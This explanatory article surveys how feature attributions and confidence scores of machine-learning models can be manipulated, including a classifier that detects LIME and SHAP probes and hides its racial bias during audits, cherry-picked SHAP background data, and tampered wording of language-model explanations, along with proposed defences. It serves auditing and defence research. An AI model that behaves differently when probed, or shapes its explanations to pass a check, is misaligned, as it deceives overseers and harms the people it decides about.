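# Manipulated AI explanations and confidence scores, and the misplaced trust they create

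## What explanations and confidence scores tell a reviewer

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, what illness a patient has and which defendants can wait for trial at home. The people who check those decisions usually cannot see the model's reasons directly, so they rely on an explanation, which names the parts of the input that mattered, and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the model is to be right. Since 2019, researchers have found ways to alter both so that a biased or wrong model looks sound, or a sound prediction looks doubtful. Such changes would mislead the reviewer, meaning anyone who uses an explanation or a confidence score to judge a decision or a model. The provider, meaning the company or institution that builds or runs the model and supplies its explanations, often has the most to gain from them.

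Suppose a loan officer, a typical reviewer, sees an application with a score of 0.20, the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. Next to it are a recommendation to refuse, a short list of reasons (low income, then age) and a confidence figure of 80 per cent. The score shows how far the applicant falls below the bank's cut-off, so the officer can pick out the near misses. The list of reasons should reveal whether the decision rests on an input unrelated to repayment or on a sensitive feature, an attribute such as race or sex (or, for this bank, age) that the decision should not depend on. The confidence figure should reveal when the recommendation is little better than a guess. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example, in which a human doctor should take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

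A list of the reasons for a prediction can reveal problems that an accuracy test misses. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the diagnosis. A model that relied on the ID could do well on test patients from the same dataset and then fail on new ones, but a reviewer who saw "patient ID" in the list of reasons would notice the problem. The loan officer uses such a list to decide whether to act on one prediction, while an auditor, an outside reviewer who tests a model for a regulator, a client or the public, uses many of them to decide whether the model is fit for use.

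### Black boxes and post hoc explanations

A black box is a model whose outputs a reviewer can see without seeing how it produced them. The bank may keep the model secret, and even with full access few people could follow a network with millions of weights. The reviewer instead gets a post hoc explanation, an account of the decision that a separate method produces afterwards. Because the method is separate, its account is not guaranteed to match the model's computation.

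Some methods explain the whole model at once. They train a small, readable copy, for instance a list of if-then rules, to give the same answers as the black box. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, judge such a copy $c$ of a black box $b$ by its fidelity, the share of cases on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(c)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{I}\big(c(x)=b(x)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test cases, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. A rule list that agrees with the bank's model on 930 of 1,000 applicants has a fidelity of 0.93. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the answers were reached for the same reasons. If postcode and race are closely correlated in a city, a rule that refuses applicants from certain postcodes can agree almost everywhere with a model that refuses applicants by race, and a reviewer who sees only the rule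 will not learn that the model used race.

### LIME

Other methods explain one prediction at a time, usually with a feature attribution: a number for each input saying how much it contributed. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, gets these numbers by experiment. It needs only the ability to send the model inputs and read the answers. For the refused applicant it works like this:

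1. Make many altered copies of the application, with a different income here and a different age there. (For a text, LIME deletes words. For a photo, it greys out patches.)
2. Send each copy to the black box and record the score that comes back.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application. The 2016 paper uses $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the real case $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight fades.
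4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few inputs. Its slopes are the explanation.

The fitting step looks for the simple model $g$, from a family $G$ of simple models, that solves

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the black box and $z'$ is a simplified description of the copy $z$ (which words are present, say). The loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises the line for missing the black box's scores, most heavily near the real applicant. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, so that the result stays short enough to read.

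The slopes hold only near this applicant, and income may matter quite differently for someone richer. They are also estimated from made-up applications, some of them impossible, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited these unrealistic applications to build a discriminatory classifier whose explanations look harmless.

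LIME helps people catch bad models when nobody is trying to mislead them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of fresh web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. The team also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all done some machine-learning coursework. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing the image patches LIME highlighted. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. These were small tests on 2016 models. More importantly, the experimenters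 wanted the flaw to come out. They ran LIME themselves and had not built the classifier to behave differently under probing.

### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between the applicant's score and a typical score among the model's inputs. It uses Shapley values, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

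A made-up loan model has two inputs, income and age. The applicant is 25 and earns $30,000, and the comparison case is a 50-year-old who earns $60,000. Combining their incomes and ages gives four possible applications, which the model scores as follows.

| | Age 50 | Age 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Income $60,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Income $30,000 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The score has to travel from 0.70 to 0.20. Change income first and it drops by 0.20 (to 0.50), after which the change of age costs another 0.30. Change age first and it drops by only 0.10 (to 0.60), and income then costs 0.40. The order matters because, in this model, being young hurts more when income is low. Shapley's rule is to average over the orders:

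- Income: (−0.20 − 0.40) / 2 = −0.30
- Age: (−0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.20

The two attributions sum to −0.50, exactly the applicant's score minus the background score. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. For any number of inputs, the attribution for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the full set of inputs and $v(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ take the applicant's values and the rest take background values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs it is always one half.

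If the comparison case is instead a 25-year-old who earns $60,000, the starting score is 0.60 and age is the same in both cases, so the attributions become −0.40 for income and zero for age. They still sum correctly, to 0.20 − 0.60. The model, the applicant and the refusal are unchanged, but the explanation no longer attributes any of the difference in scores to age. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with the function $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each input gets half the credit when the comparison point is (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it when the comparison point is (1, 0). They call this disagreement without error, since each attribution is correct for its own comparison.

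In practice, SHAP compares the applicant with a sample of cases, called the background data, and averages the results. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that the standard software library cuts a large sample down to 100 cases drawn at random. Exact calculation needs a value for every subset of inputs, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so Lundberg and Lee also supply an approximation called Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it uses a weighted linear fit, but with weights chosen so that the slopes come out as Shapley values. It also relies on invented cases, as LIME does, which it makes by combining the applicant's details with other people's.

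Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with local accuracy and two other reasonable properties. This gives SHAP an advantage over LIME, whose weights are chosen by rule of thumb. But the theorem takes the value function $v$ as given, so it doesn't specify what should replace a missing input. That depends on the choice of background data.

### Saliency maps

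For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, a heat map marking the parts of the picture that most affect the prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes one in a single backward pass through the network. It takes the derivative of the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ with respect to each pixel of the image $I$, at the actual image $I_0$: $w=\partial S_c/\partial I\,|_{I_0}$. The brightness of a point on the map is the size of that derivative, or in a colour photo the largest of the red, green and blue values. A tiny change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot, and reviewers tend to read a bright region as the thing the network recognised. A doctor would want the bright region to fall on the tumour and not on the label in the corner of the scan. But the derivative is the slope at one exact image, and it can be very different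 at another image that looks the same to a person.

### Confidence, calibration and ECE

A classifier normally assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its confidence is the largest of these. The loan model gives a 0.20 chance of repayment and a 0.80 chance of default, so the officer's screen shows 80 per cent. That number is trustworthy if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In Guo and colleagues' example, a well-calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 right. More formally, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ should be correct, for every $p$.

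The common summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into $M$ equal bands of confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, counting each band by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in band $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of predictions in the band that are right, and conf is their average confidence. For the 100 predictions at 0.80 with 80 right, the gap is zero and so is the ECE. Another 100 predictions at 0.95, again with 80 right, would form a new band with a gap of 0.15. That band would hold half the predictions, so the ECE would be 0.075.

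A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide large errors for a small group. If a lender's confidence figures are accurate for 980 applicants and off by 0.40 for 20 others in a separate band, the ECE is only 0.008. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any band. It would reveal the error for these 20 applicants unless their band also included a few hundred people with accurate figures. Both measures also require known outcomes, and a lender rarely finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

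Confidence scores are often poorly calibrated even when no one has manipulated them. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. A 110-layer network was more accurate than a 5-layer one from 1998, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration methods, cites a 2021 comparison in which newer image models, including Vision Transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated. Guo and colleagues also found that temperature scaling, which rescales a network's outputs by a single number, corrected much of the miscalibration on most datasets, but *VOLTA* cites a 2019 evaluation that found such corrections less effective than reported.

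### Inaccurate explanations and shaped ones

Explanations can go wrong by accident too. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's fitting procedure adds its own uncertainty, which a bare list of reasons leaves out. Different methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations gave the same order of importance.

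People can misread an accurate explanation. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, describe a study in which people watched robots cross a field of boulders and lava. One robot explained itself by displaying unlabelled numbers, which were its internal estimates of how good each move was. People with and without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, even when they could not interpret them. The researchers had meant no harm and had not expected this. They call such an effect a pitfall, and a design intended to deceive a dark pattern. They add that a pitfall becomes a dark pattern once someone sets it on purpose.

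The same change to the data can be routine or manipulative. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) examined one person from US census data on income. SHAP ranked age as the most important input for that person, with a weight of 0.99. When they replaced exact ages with 12 equal ranges, without changing the classifier, age fell to fifth place, with a weight of 0.37. Analysts often group ages into ranges for ordinary reasons, but a lender worried about a discrimination suit could do it to make age rank lower, and the resulting chart would be identical.

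A reviewer cannot tell a deliberately shaped explanation from an accidentally misleading one by looking at it. Any evidence of intent is in how someone chose the settings and what else they tried first. The distinction also affects which checks work. Rerunning LIME with fresh random copies will reveal an unstable explanation, but a shaped one may come out the same every time. Looking at many cases helps with random errors because they partly cancel, but shaped explanations all lean in the direction that suits whoever shaped them.

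### Where someone can tamper

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and sorts attacks by what the attacker changes and what stays the same. If we extend this scheme to confidence scores and prose explanations, there are six points where an attacker can tamper.

| What someone changes | What stays the same | Who controls it |
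|---|---|---|
| The input | The prediction | Whoever submits or handles the case |
| The model | Its predictions on real cases | The provider, or a contractor who trains it |
| The background data | The model | The provider, if it supplies the sample |
| The choice among explanations | The model | The provider |
| The confidence output | The predicted answer | The provider, through the model; an outsider, through the input |
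| The wording | The predicted answer | The provider, or anyone who can reach the text on its way to the reader |

The provider influences five of the six, and the loan officer influences none. This is harmless when both sides want to find any flaws, as when engineers debug their own model, but much less so when the provider profits from the reviewer's approval.

Tampering with the input is mainly a method used by outsiders. An imperceptible change to a photo can alter the heat map without changing the predicted label. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) uses similar changes to raise or lower the model's confidence, again leaving the label the same. A model's owner can change confidence more directly, through training. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario in which a dishonest lender trains its model to report low confidence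 for people it would rather not serve.

By definition, the reviewer cannot see the model itself. Slack and colleagues assume that regulators and customers can query the model but not inspect it, so the provider is free to decide how it responds to the unusual inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. An auditor who runs SHAP independently still needs background data, and Laberge and colleagues describe a company that cites privacy and hands over only a subset of its records, chosen by the company itself. The provider also decides how to encode the data before any explanation method is applied, as with Hwang and colleagues' age ranges.

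A company can mislead a reviewer by choosing which explanation to show, without stating anything false. Many different rule lists can match a black-box model with high fidelity, and Aïvodji and colleagues show that a company can generate a batch of them and present the one that looks fairest. They use the term "fairwashing" for explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair. They also see a legal loophole, because European data-protection law calls for explanations of important automated decisions without saying precisely what a valid explanation is.

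The wording of explanations became a target once language models began to write them. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) assume an attacker who can change only the text that argues for the answer, not the question, the answer or the options on the screen. The attacker might alter the prompt, corrupt the data used to fine-tune the model, or rewrite the text in the software between the model and the user. In one of the paper's examples, a central template sets the style of every explanation in a clinical tool, so a single edit to the template would reach every doctor who uses the tool.

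## A discriminatory classifier that LIME and SHAP report as harmless

Because LIME and SHAP rely on artificial cases, Slack and colleagues could build classifiers that decide by race or sex alone but whose explanations suggest that neither matters. In their scenario, a company wants to use such a classifier for bail, parole or credit decisions. Customers and regulators are unlikely to approve it if they discover the bias, so the company has to pass a check with LIME or SHAP while still discriminating. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this to the diesel scandal, in which Volkswagen cars detected an emissions test and ran cleaner until it was over.

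### Telling a test from a real case

The version of LIME that Slack and colleagues tested makes artificial cases by adding random noise to every value in a record. A defendant can end up with minus one prior convictions, or with 0.6 in a column where real records contain only 0 or 1. SHAP mixes one person's details with other people's, which produces less strange cases but ignores how values are related. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a housing dataset with columns for size and price. To explain a prediction about a large house, SHAP replaces its price with prices from elsewhere in the data, so many of its test cases are large houses at small-house prices.

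Slack and colleagues reduced real defendants' records and LIME's noisy copies of them to two dimensions and plotted the result. The copies were spread very differently from the originals. If the difference is visible in two dimensions, a classifier that uses every column should be able to tell them apart easily.

Their disguised model has three parts: a biased rule $f$, a harmless rule $\psi$ that uses only an irrelevant input, and a detector that chooses between them. The combined classifier $e$ is

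$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if the detector classes } x \text{ as a real case}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To train the detector, the company takes its own records and makes an artificial version of each, using LIME's or SHAP's published method. It labels each record as real or artificial and trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, in this case 100. The company doesn't need to know when the audit will happen or which people the auditor will ask about.

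For one defendant in their data, LIME gives race a coefficient of −0.42 and the other inputs an average of zero when the biased rule runs on its own. The company then adds the detector and a decoy column of random zeros and ones unrelated to race. The defendant's real record still goes to the biased rule, so the decision stays the same. LIME's noisy copies go to the harmless rule, whose answer depends only on the decoy. When LIME fits its line to those answers, the coefficient for race is 0 and the coefficient for the decoy is 0.42. These coefficients accurately describe how the model treats the copies, but not how it treats the defendant's real record.

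### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica collected, contains the criminal histories and risk scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. Each biased rule used a single feature. The COMPAS rule rated every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. The Communities and Crime rule used the white share of a community's population, and the German Credit rule used the applicant's sex.

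For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoys were made-up random columns, which would probably raise questions if they appeared in a real list of reasons. For German Credit, the decoy was a column already in the data, the loan rate as a percentage of income. This is more worrying because a loan officer would find nothing odd about seeing it at the top of the list.

The team built each disguised classifier on 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the share of test cases in which the disguise kept race or sex from ranking first in the explanation. The last column gives the share in which the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased rule.

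| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decision as the biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that the explanations did not flag race or sex as important in any test case. This fairly summarizes most of the LIME results but not the SHAP results.

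According to Slack and colleagues, SHAP resists two decoys better because of its summing rule, local accuracy. With two decoys, the harmless rule answers 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the average answer is 0.5 and a person's decoys are 1 and 0. The answer is then 1, and SHAP must divide the difference of 0.5 among the features. Knowing either decoy alone leaves the average at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1, so each decoy gets 0.25. A single decoy would have received the whole 0.5.

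The split matters because the detector sometimes mistakes one of SHAP's artificial cases for a real one. The biased rule then handles that case, and SHAP gives race some of the credit. Race needs more than half of the total credit to rank first against one decoy, but only a little over a third against two equal decoys. LIME's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, and the two decoys ranked first and second in nearly every LIME explanation.

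### What the disguise costs the provider

The detector can also mistake a real defendant for an artificial case. The defendant then gets the harmless rule's answer, which on COMPAS amounts to a coin toss, instead of the biased answer the company intended. This never happened in the tests against LIME, where the disguised models matched the biased ones on 100% of cases. Against SHAP, whose artificial cases are harder to tell from real ones, they matched on 75% to 91% of cases.

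Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack and got similar figures against SHAP for COMPAS (91% to 93%) and German Credit (83%). But on Communities and Crime they got 97% to 99%, where Slack and colleagues had reported 75%. The lower figure seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up, so it would be unwise to count on it as a deterrent.

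Slack and colleagues also varied the quality of the detector on COMPAS, measured by its F1 score. This score combines the share of artificial cases the detector catches with the share of flagged cases that are actually artificial, and a perfect detector scores 1. Race kept appearing in LIME's explanations until the score reached about 0.8, and beyond that LIME was very easy to fool. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but race faded from them gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid it completely.

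The attack worked equally well when the team changed how quickly LIME's weights fade with distance, or replaced SHAP's 10 background cases with 5 or 15. But classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor who runs both methods would therefore catch a company that had prepared only for LIME, and might catch one that had prepared only for SHAP.

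The number of explanations a reviewer sees also matters. A judge who reads one SHAP explanation from the disguised COMPAS model will usually see a feature other than race ranked first. An auditor who runs SHAP on the whole test set of about 617 defendants will see race ranked first for around 100 of them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that even a few such cases would raise the alarm. Reading more LIME explanations of the same dataset would not help, since the decoy came first every time.

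### Making the artificial cases more realistic

If the attack works because the artificial cases look artificial, the obvious defence is to generate more realistic ones. That defence works only until the provider trains its detector on the new cases, so it is of little use to a regulator.

Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, tested both stages. They replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates records and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. They also used the second network to filter out unconvincing records before LIME used them. They then attacked this version of LIME twice, once with the original disguise and once with one whose designer had full access to the record generator. The table shows how often race or sex ranked first in the explanation.

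| Dataset | Ordinary LIME, original disguise | Realistic LIME, original disguise | Realistic LIME, adapted disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German Credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

On COMPAS the defence held up well even against the adapted disguise, but on German Credit it lost about half its effectiveness. Communities and Crime has 100 inputs, and the racial make-up of the community was among the top ten in 83% of explanations even after the provider adapted. Without the filtering step, the figure was 11%. A regulator would learn almost nothing from the first reason in these explanations, but would have good cause to investigate after reading the top ten.

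Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja ran a broader version of this test. They tried three record generators in LIME and SHAP, gave the attacker the same three, and tested most combinations of attack and defence. The best generator overall was based on random forests. It made LIME considerably harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit, though not on Communities and Crime. They suspect this is because many of that dataset's columns depend on each other. For instance, the population shares of the racial groups have to add up to 100%. A generator that doesn't follow this rule produces impossible communities, which the detector can learn to recognise. Another generator, a neural network, made LIME easier to fool than before, probably because its settings were poorly chosen.

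They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling instead of fitting a line. It was already quite robust without a new generator, and they recommend it for sensitive uses, although it is slower. In a further test on COMPAS, the provider switched to the harmless rule only when the detector's confidence was very high. At some confidence thresholds, the explanations exposed the bias less often, but in their judgement still often enough to warn a regulator.

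On ordinary models that nobody has manipulated, LIME with the better generators gave considerably different explanations from the old version, so an auditor would have to decide which to believe. For SHAP the differences were small. The generators also need realistic data to learn from, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. But a company that chooses which records to hand over can skew SHAP's explanations without changing the model.

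A simpler change is to compare each person mainly with similar people. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues did this by giving nearby background cases more weight in SHAP (*On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, 2021). Mixing the details of two similar people produces fewer impossible combinations. Detectors trained on the resulting cases did significantly worse than on ordinary SHAP's, so a provider would find it harder to adapt. The evidence about the explanations themselves is thinner, since it covers ten people from COMPAS. For them, the decoy got no weight and race got a larger share than under ordinary SHAP.

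The method also explains something different from ordinary SHAP, namely why this applicant's score differs from the scores of similar applicants. As the neighbourhood shrinks, all the attributions shrink towards zero. Someone has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and this is another setting that a provider can dispute.

### Ignoring answers about impossible people

An auditor can also keep SHAP's artificial cases and refuse to count the unrealistic ones. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, changed SHAP's value function to

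$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(X_S)\,\mathbb{I}(X_S\in Z)\big]}{P(X_S\in Z)}$$

Here $X_S$ is the mixed case that SHAP builds for the inputs in $S$, $Z$ is the set of cases that count as realistic, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 inside $Z$ and 0 outside, so the formula averages the model's outputs over realistic cases only. Taufiq and colleagues proved that if two models have the same outputs everywhere in $Z$, their explanations are identical, even if the models differ elsewhere. A harmless rule that operates only outside $Z$ therefore has no effect on the explanation.

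They repeated the experiment on 500 cases each from COMPAS and Communities and Crime. Race came first for most cases, and the decoys came first for none. But they used the same detector to define $Z$ and to switch between the biased and harmless rules, so the auditor in this test knows exactly where the provider switches rules, which a real auditor would not. A provider could use a stricter detector, which would send some cases that the auditor counted as realistic to the harmless rule. The proof would then no longer apply, and the experiment doesn't show how much this would weaken the defence.

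An older way to avoid impossible people is to fill in missing inputs with values typical of people who share the known ones. But this method also credits an input for being correlated with another input that the model uses. In the same experiment, Taufiq and colleagues had deliberately made the decoys correlate with race, so the older method ranked the decoys first more often than race. The new method reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a made-up test with two correlated inputs, only one of which affected the model, it ranked the unused input first in 4% of cases, even though nobody had tampered with anything. Ordinary SHAP made no such errors until the model was disguised, and then it made them in more than half of cases.

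### Looking for the switch

Carmichael and Scheirer try to detect the disguise itself. Their auditor collects realistic records and runs the model on them. For each further input, the auditor finds the 15 nearest records and checks how well the model's prediction agrees with its predictions for those neighbours. Disagreement is a warning sign, because similar inputs usually get similar predictions. The auditor compares a batch of real cases with a batch of artificial ones generated by LIME or SHAP. If the artificial batch has much more disagreement, the model is probably switching rules.

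With the right alarm threshold, the method separated all ten disguised models from the six undisguised ones. For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 worked. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 worked, because LIME's noisy copies are so strange that even an undisguised model behaves oddly on them. Carmichael and Scheirer could find this narrow range because they knew which models were disguised. A real auditor would have to set the threshold beforehand, and six undisguised models are too few to estimate how often the method would raise a false alarm.

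They also propose a fix that discards the suspicious artificial cases before LIME or SHAP uses them. With this fix, the explanations showed race or sex again in nearly all of the experiments. With LIME and a single decoy on Communities and Crime, race ranked only second, though the alarm still went off.

All of these tests used the original attack, so none of them examined how a provider might respond to the alarm. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that they did not consider a provider who uses the disguise only occasionally, and that realistic records can be expensive to collect. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) found that the alarm still caught the original kind of disguise on four datasets but missed a model that hid its reliance on an input without any switching, so a clean result rules out at most one form of concealment.

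### Combining LIME and SHAP

The 2020 experiment is still a standard test for new explanation methods. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) follows its set-up on the same three datasets. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) re-ran the COMPAS part, mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results. They found that LIME holds up against weak detectors but fails abruptly against good ones, while SHAP starts to fail earlier but gets worse slowly. They tried to exploit this difference with a combined method, also called SHLIME, which multiplies each input's LIME value by its SHAP value.

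SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that SHLIME is more reliable than either LIME or SHAP alone. But they tested it only with detectors built to fool one method or the other, and Slack and colleagues had already found that a detector built to fool LIME does not fool SHAP. A provider who knew about SHLIME would presumably train one detector on both kinds of artificial case. If LIME and SHAP then both gave race a value near zero, the product of those values would also be near zero. Chauhan and colleagues had planned to build a detector against SHLIME but found the task too large and left it as the next step. They also have not yet compared SHLIME with LIME and SHAP as an everyday explanation method.

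The multiplication also loses the direction of an input's effect, although it preserves the ranking by size. Chauhan and colleagues justify it by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, so they can serve as a scaling factor. But SHAP values can be negative, as both were for the refused loan applicant earlier. If both methods give an input a negative value, meaning that it counts against the applicant, its SHLIME value would be positive.

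### Comparing the decisions themselves

An auditor could catch every model in the 2020 experiment without LIME or SHAP, by comparing real decisions across groups. Slack and colleagues give their biased classifiers a demographic parity ratio of 0. This ratio divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the other group's, so equal treatment gives 1. On COMPAS, the biased rule rates 0% of African-American defendants low risk and 100% of everyone else. The disguise barely changes these rates, because the detector is meant to preserve the biased decisions the company wants. Even the version built to fool SHAP, which departs from the biased rule in 9% of cases, would have a ratio of only about 0.1 if it did so at the same rate in both groups.

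This check requires only a list of actual decisions and each person's race, with no artificial cases. It works so well here because the biased rule uses only race. If a lender used race only to decide borderline applications, the gap would be much smaller, and the lender could attribute some of it to differences in income or credit history.

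## A company that chooses the data behind its own SHAP audit

A lender that refuses one group more often than another can argue that the difference comes from income or credit history, and that its model does not use race. This is sometimes true, and an auditor can use SHAP to test it, by dividing the difference between the groups among the model's inputs. But Laberge and colleagues showed in 2022 that a company can rig this test without changing its model, by choosing which of its records the auditor uses as background data. They call the method Fool SHAP.

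They illustrate the company's argument with made-up data on hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. Past decisions depended only on height and muscle mass, yet employers hired 73% of the men and 11% of the women. Any model that predicts those decisions well will favour men. The auditor therefore can't judge the model by the gap alone and has to find out whether it also uses a candidate's sex.

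### Dividing the gap among the inputs

The auditor in this scenario starts with the model's output for every person in the company's data, along with each person's group. These outputs confirm that one group does worse. The auditor then pairs people from the worse-off group with people from the better-off group, uses SHAP to explain the difference in output for each pair, and averages the results. For input $i$ the average is

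$$\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{F},\,z\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[\phi_i(f,x,z)\big],\qquad \sum_i\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{F}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{B}}[f(z)]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the worse-off group, $\mathcal{B}$ is the better-off group, used as the background, and $\phi_i(f,x,z)$ is the Shapley value of input $i$ when SHAP compares person $x$ with person $z$. By the second equation, the averages add up to the gap between the groups. The auditor blocks the model if the sensitive feature accounts for much of the gap, but if it accounts for little, the company can attribute the gap to inputs that the auditor may find acceptable.

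These comparisons need full records, which the company considers private. The company and the auditor agree that the company will send a sample from each group and let the auditor query the model with any input. The company first runs the test privately on random samples and sees that the company would fail. But it can't send just any flattering sample, because the auditor can check whether the outputs in the sample look like a random draw from the full list.

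### Two samples with the same outputs

Suppose a hiring model has three yes-or-no inputs: $s$ is 1 for a man, $h$ is 1 for a tall person, and $k$ is 1 for someone with a training certificate. Its output is $\max(s\times h,\,k)$. The model accepts everyone who has a certificate, as well as tall men who don't. It refuses tall women without a certificate, so it discriminates by sex.

The auditor wants to explain why the model refused a short woman with no certificate, whose inputs are (0, 0, 0). The model accepts all the men in the company's data, of whom half are tall with no certificate, (1, 1, 0), and half are short with one, (1, 0, 1).

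The woman differs from the tall men in sex and height. Changing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, and changing the other then has no effect, so SHAP splits the difference equally between the two inputs. She differs from the short men in sex and in having no certificate. Sex doesn't affect a short person's output, so SHAP attributes the whole difference to the certificate.

| Men in the background | Sex | Height | Certificate |
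|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, no certificate | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Short, with certificate | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Half of each (the full data) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

If the company sends only the short men, the attribution to sex falls from −0.25 to 0, and the missing certificate seems to explain the whole refusal. Every output in the background is still 1, as in the full data, so a test on outputs would not reveal the selection, however large the sample. An auditor who knew the heights of all the men would notice that the tall ones were missing.

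The company can change the attribution to sex by choosing which men to send because sex and height interact in the model, where being a man helps only if the man is tall. With a purely additive model, the choice would make no difference. If being a man always added 0.3 to the score, sex would get an attribution of −0.3 in a comparison with any man, and everyone in the background is a man. For other models, the company can't shrink the average attribution below the smallest one that sex gets in a comparison with a single man.

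In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreements between explanation methods to interactions like this one and to correlations between inputs. They propose splitting the data into regions where both effects are weak and explaining the model separately in each. In the hiring example, an auditor could do this by comparing people without certificates only with each other, which would reveal that the company had sent no men without certificates.

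### How the company picks its sample

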